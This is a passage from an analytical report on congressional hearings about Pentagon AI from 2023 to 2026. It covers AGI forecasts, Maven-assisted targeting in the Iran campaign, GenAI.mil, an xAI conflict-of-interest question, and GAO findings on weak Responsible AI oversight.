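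Kim then asked Mahmoudian whether the US should work towards an international treaty. "I completely agree," she said, but then talked about regulation at home and cooperation with allies. She didn't say what a treaty should forbid, and an agreement among allies would not bind China. Moulton, by contrast, had said in May 2022 that he wanted rivals to accept similar limits. Kim did not ask the other two witnesses about a treaty, though Kitchen called for global norms and agreements on military AI in his written statement, also without specifying their terms.

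Khanna asked whether some kinds of AI should require a Pentagon clearance, as nuclear technology does. Wang answered that secrecy rules already restrict any model trained on classified data, and that the department's most advanced systems would probably be trained on such data. He did not know whether the department needed further rules. His answer is fair for military models but does not cover commercial ones, which Kitchen had just described as very useful to hackers.

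### How far away was AGI?

Khanna told the witnesses he had been surprised to hear Musk say that AGI was five to six years away, and asked for their own estimates. According to NBC San Diego, Musk had actually given that timeline for something more advanced, digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything".

Wang called AGI "an ill-defined concept". Gallagher, who had banned acronyms, asked him to define it, and Wang said it meant an AI that is generally intelligent in the way humans are. He added that existing systems had trouble even with "basic math" and that AGI should not meaningfully affect plans for economic or military leadership. He also said that predicting when it would arrive often distracted people from existing technology. Kitchen and Mahmoudian both called Musk's timeline "aspirational". Mahmoudian thought AI was moving in that direction,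 though "obviously, not in 5 years", and wanted investment in safety to keep pace with research.

Musk's estimate implied a date between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis gave nearly the same window in October 2026. He expected a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* for The Free Press Journal. His co-founder Shane Legg expected it sooner, giving a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

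This doesn't make Musk a reliable forecaster. Marcus (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that in April 2024 Musk expected AI to be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and that he has since moved a similar forecast to the end of 2027.

Wang's complaint about definitions has held up well. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes a panel of experts and skilled forecasters that defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date, from answers given in April and May 2026, was 2050, but such groups have tended to be too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that experts, elite forecasters and the public had all expected too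 little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Wang's example has not held up. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof is machine-verified, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). It was fair to say in July 2023 that language models were bad at arithmetic, but that was a poor reason to leave AGI out of military planning. The Pentagon often takes years to buy and field a system, so if Musk's dates had even a modest chance of being right, it needed to start preparing then.

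## The Pentagon's AI chiefs return, 2024 to 2026

Martell returned to the subcommittee on 22 March 2024, about three weeks before he left the job. He appeared with Sherman and Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who ran the department's networks. The House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025) records Gallagher telling them that a year of directives on AI, software and security seemed to have brought "little progress". Sherman replied that the department had only been starting on cloud computing a year earlier and had since placed more than 47 orders under a shared contract, with over 50 more on the way. Martell said his office had built a "virtuous cycle", in which useful tools lead commanders to ask for more and developers keep improving them. He fully agreed that the work had to go faster.

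Gallagher asked Martell how he would measure his own tenure, and Martell answered, "Massive increase in demand for getting it right." Demand is a poorer measure than the speed of delivery and use he had proposed in 2023, because commanders also ask for good data when they don't have it. The better evidence was that engineers sat beside troops in experiments every 90 days and changed the software within days, and that his office had signed many of its contracts with smaller companies in 30 to 60 days.

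Moulton complained that the military downloaded data from many F-35 flights and then threw it out for lack of storage. He asked when this would stop, and Martell said he did not have the expertise to answer. Moulton's complaint supports Wang's claim that the Pentagon wastes data.

Martell also warned Gaetz that checking chatbots' output takes "a very high cognitive load", so they are safest when they help experts and most dangerous when they let novices replace experts.

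Douglas Matty, the next CDAO to testify, appeared on 8 May 2025 with Katie Arrington, the acting chief information officer. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, was now chairman. The hearing lasted 66 minutes, according to the Defense Department's *DOD Officials Discuss IT and AI Posture With House Committee* (2025), and much of it concerned radio spectrum and personnel records. Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, asked how the department balanced AI's speed against the law of war. Matty described a framework of legal, ethical, technical and policy safeguards and a council of 16 nations, according to a Nimitz Tech summary (2025). He later left to work on the Golden Dome missile defense project, and his deputy, Andrew Mapes, filled in, according to DefenseScoop's *Douglas Matty*.

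Cameron Stanley, at least the fourth person to run the office since Martell, testified on 14 May 2026. He appeared with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and Owen West, who had led the Defense Innovation Unit for seven weeks. It was a posture hearing, a regular session on the state and plans of part of the department. It was also the first since the AI office began reporting to Michael instead of the deputy secretary.

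### How Maven supports targeting

The Maven Smart System takes in drone video, other imagery, intercepted signals and commercial data. Its models detect and identify objects and alert analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Analysts can then check what the software has flagged instead of watching hours of footage. Hundreds of people can work on the possible targets at once, and commanders decide what to strike.

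Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, reported that Maven had more than 50,000 users, from troops in the field to the president. He explained that detecting objects had not been enough because analysts still had to turn between eight disconnected screens and assemble the results in PowerPoint. Maven's engineers worked beside the analysts and rebuilt that process around how the analysts made decisions. If he is right, much of the time Maven saves comes from ending the copying between systems, and that need not shorten the time people spend thinking about a target.

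### 13,000 targets in 38 days

Stanley told members that Maven and the office's data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

Each target would have had four minutes of review only if one person had handled them all in turn. A hundred reviewers working eight-hour shifts could have given each target more than two hours, while ten could have given each about 14 minutes. Planners may also have studied fixed sites such as air bases long before the war. But a target can also wait two hours in a queue and then get only a brief look. No member asked how many people reviewed the targets, how long they spent, or how many of the software's suggestions they rejected, which the committee needed to know to judge the quality of review. Stanley also did not say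 how many of the 13,000 targets were found by Maven and how many were already chosen by people and then managed in the system.

His claims about speed are also unclear. The written statement says that Maven and the data platform cut "targeting timelines from days into seconds". A page later, it says that the time to "synchronize targeting" in the Middle East fell "from weeks to hours". The two claims may describe different steps, since software can search imagery in seconds while staffs still need hours to match targets with aircraft and weapons. Admiral Cooper had similarly said in March, in remarks carried by Newswav, that AI could turn processes taking hours or even days into seconds. But he was describing tools that sift data, and he added that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

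At the hearing, Stanley gave only the faster version, saying, "What once took days now takes seconds." The difference matters because a person can review a target in hours but can hardly do so in seconds.

Two other figures were more impressive in Stanley's spoken testimony than in the written statement. The statement says the office can award a certain type of flexible contract in as little as 45 days, but he told members six days, according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. The six days may be a newer record or refer to another kind of contract. The statement also says China had invested $150 to $300 billion in energy and computing for AI, but Stanley told members "upwards of $300 billion". No member asked about any of these differences. The written statement also credits the department with 640 million acres of land, which is roughly what the entire federal government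 owns.

### Data, projects and chatbots

Stanley's office was converting Advana into a War Data Platform. Advana would still handle finance and audits, while the new platform would be the "single source of truth" for combat and intelligence data. This is the closest the department has come to the central repository Wang wanted.

Brad Finstad, a Minnesota Republican, asked why troops still tracked inventory in Excel when large retailers knew where every toothbrush was. Stanley called it "a fundamental data problem" and said the department first had to settle how it collected, stored and structured its data. He had issued several "data decrees" to enforce common standards. Martell had described much the same problem three years earlier.

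The office had also launched seven "pacesetting projects", small, fast efforts modelled on Project Maven, so Wang's complaint that nothing had followed Maven no longer holds. Three are for combat. Swarm Forge develops semi-autonomous drone swarms, and Ender's Foundry simulates battles to work out tactics for people and machines. Agent Network is meant to put AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, into command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

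Open Arsenal and Project GRANT are intelligence projects meant to remove barriers between military and intelligence data. It is unclear what GRANT would do with the data. According to the official description, as quoted by the Revolving Door Project, it would turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The remaining two are Enterprise Agents, a guide to building agents for office work, and GenAI.mil, which gives the department's three million personnel access to commercial chatbots.

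GenAI.mil had the clearest numbers. *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026) reported 1.4 million users and 65 million prompts in five months. Stanley's statement gives 1.2 million users, probably from an earlier count. The reach is impressive, but Michael's totals average only about nine prompts per user per month, so many people must have tried it a few times and stopped.

Michael's best example was an operations order, the document that tells each unit in a large force what to do. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil and nine writers to produce one for an exercise in six weeks. Such orders used to take six to nine months and run to more than 2,000 pages. He did not say who checked the result or how many errors they found, though given Martell's warning, the checking may be the hardest part.

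West said the military was buying drones faster. His unit helps run Drone Dominance, a program that commits in advance to $1.1 billion in purchases so that small companies can plan and raise money. Of 25 finalists, 23 were start-ups or new to the department. Military operators fly and judge the drones in the competitions, sometimes after two hours' preparation. Training and doctrine were further behind. Vindman quoted a complaint by the retired general David Petraeus that the US was buying drones without any joint doctrine for how autonomous forces should operate. West agreed that the military needed one and said the work was under way.

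### Michael's xAI shares

Khanna asked about Michael's shares in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. *The Guardian* had reported that Michael disclosed the shares in March 2025 and sold them in early 2026. Michael said he gained about 500 percent. The department had a $200 million contract with xAI at the time.

Michael answered that the previous CDAO had signed the contract in the summer of 2025, before that office came under him in the fall. He said he then recused himself and took no part in any xAI matter while he held the stock. Khanna asked why Michael had not made the recusal public. Michael said that his original ethics filing did not cover the AI office because he did not yet run it, and that he had contacted the department's ethics office as soon as he took it over. Khanna said he was satisfied.

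Michael's answers were direct, and dated documents could confirm them. Khanna could usefully have asked for those dates, because GAO puts the transfer of the office in August, somewhat earlier than Michael's "fall". When asked whether he had had any input on xAI as under secretary, Michael said, "Not until I sold my holdings." This implies that he had some input afterwards, but Khanna did not ask what it was.

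A month later, in a sworn declaration for a lawsuit against xAI, the CDAO stated that a government version of Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" in the Iran war, according to Just Security. That is 500 targets a day, well above the campaign's average. "Contributed" could mean anything from summarising reports to suggesting targets. Either way, neither Stanley nor Michael had told the subcommittee that a chatbot had a part in targeting. Michael wrote in his statement that the department would "soon" bring AI models onto its classified networks, where targeting would presumably take place.

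### Sara Jacobs's question

During the war with Iran, the leaders of the House's defense committees did not know how the military was using AI against the country, NOTUS reported in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican on the Armed Services Committee, was still confident that a human was involved in each strike.

On 28 February a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 175 people, mostly children. Pentagon investigators preliminarily found that US forces were responsible. Democratic lawmakers, according to Common Dreams, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it, but nobody mentioned Minab at the May hearing.

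Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who does not sit on the subcommittee, spoke last, after the House had called a vote. She began with Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that the weapons go through rigorous testing. Weapons that work without human supervision need an additional review by senior officials.

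She then said that these rules apply to weapons, such as a drone that picks its own target. Maven is not a weapon, but at an earlier stage it identifies and classifies objects and presents some of them as possible targets. Doing this at scale can influence who is killed, even though a person makes the final decision. She asked Stanley which policy ensures human responsibility at that earlier stage.

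Stanley said there was "a variety of policies" on lethal force. They long predate AI, are standard practice for all troops, and place the responsibility on operational commanders. He called the policies "very robust" but did not name any.

Jacobs asked why AI in operational decisions had no equivalent of the directive. Stanley replied that the decision process was already robust in terms of the people involved and the data they use, and that it varied with the operation, place and objective. He deferred to the Pentagon's policy office on individual policies. He said of AI that "we view that as any other technology", to be judged by whether it makes the force more effective and efficient. He said his office therefore focused on giving AI directly to troops, who were the experts, and on combining their decisions with the technology.

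Stanley has a reasonable argument. The law of war binds a commander whatever tools the staff used, and a special directive for every planning tool would end up covering maps and spreadsheets. A narrow rule for software that nominates or ranks targets would avoid that problem. Maps don't propose targets, and rules written for human analysts can specify who must approve a strike without specifying how much checking is enough when software supplies the candidates. Stanley's comparison of AI with any other technology is also hard to reconcile with his own testimony that Maven had transformed the speed of targeting. He established that commanders are responsible, which Jacobs had not disputed, but he did not identify a policy that ensures they have the time and information to use their judgment.

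She then asked Michael whether the department was considering changes that would weaken the directive. Michael said the policy was not his and he could not promise it would never change. He expected all kinds of policies to change with the lessons of Ukraine and AI. He was not involved in any change at the time.

Finally, Jacobs asked how the department built civilian harm prevention into the design, testing and fielding of targeting tools. Stanley said this was "not the responsibility of R&E", the research and engineering organisation that includes his office. He said his staff worked closely with the responsible officials so that they understood the technical implications and commanders knew the tools' limits, and he deferred to the policy and personnel offices on the rest. Jacobs then asked whether his office considered the risk to civilians at all when it evaluated a tool.

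"Every day, Congresswoman," Stanley said. The aim was "not to limit what we do on the battlefield" but to improve decisions. AI and humans both make mistakes on their own, he said, so the department combines them to make faster and better decisions and to minimise collateral damage.

These two answers are compatible if another office sets the standard and Stanley's engineers apply it. But he described no standard, test or result. Jacobs had asked about design and testing, which a policy office cannot do for the people who build the tool. Combining people with AI may well reduce mistakes, but that depends on how they work together. A hurried officer who trusts the software may pass on its errors.

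The limited evidence does not support Stanley's hope. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, analysed early American use of Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, with no sign that the AI had reduced it. This does not prove that Maven caused the harm, and the software has changed a great deal since.

Experts pressed Jacobs's point on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a separate House body. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person pressing the button often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Mahmoudian's 2023 rule, that AI should inform lethal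 decisions and people should make them, does not settle this, because Maven already satisfies it on paper. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, proposed asking whether investigators can audit a system's decisions afterwards. For Maven, that would require a record of what the software suggested and what the reviewer did with it.

### The auditors' findings

The GAO report of 14 October 2026 helps in judging Stanley's assurances. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, the month the Iran campaign began. That month, the branch of his office in charge of "Responsible AI", the program that puts the five ethical principles into practice, had filled three of its ten authorized posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

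The department also has a council where its parts are supposed to work out shared problems with responsible AI. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the GAO report. It was therefore inactive when Matty described the department's safeguards to Vindman in May 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap.

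The military services and agencies do most of the work on their own systems, so empty posts do not show that any particular system is unsafe. GAO therefore asked ten of them about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that four said none of their requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten cases are too few to represent all 378, but they cast doubt on a general claim that the safeguards are robust.

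GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles and how often it meets, and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both recommendations. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

The Armed Services Committee has apparently held no public hearing on AI since May. That may change after the November 2026 elections. Adam Smith of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, is seeking to become chairman again (Sampson, 2026, *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair*). His *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, 2026) calls for more public testimony by senior officials and for a revived subcommittee for investigations, whose subjects would include the Iran war and favoritism in contracts. The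 statement does not mention AI, although an inquiry into either subject could lead to Maven.
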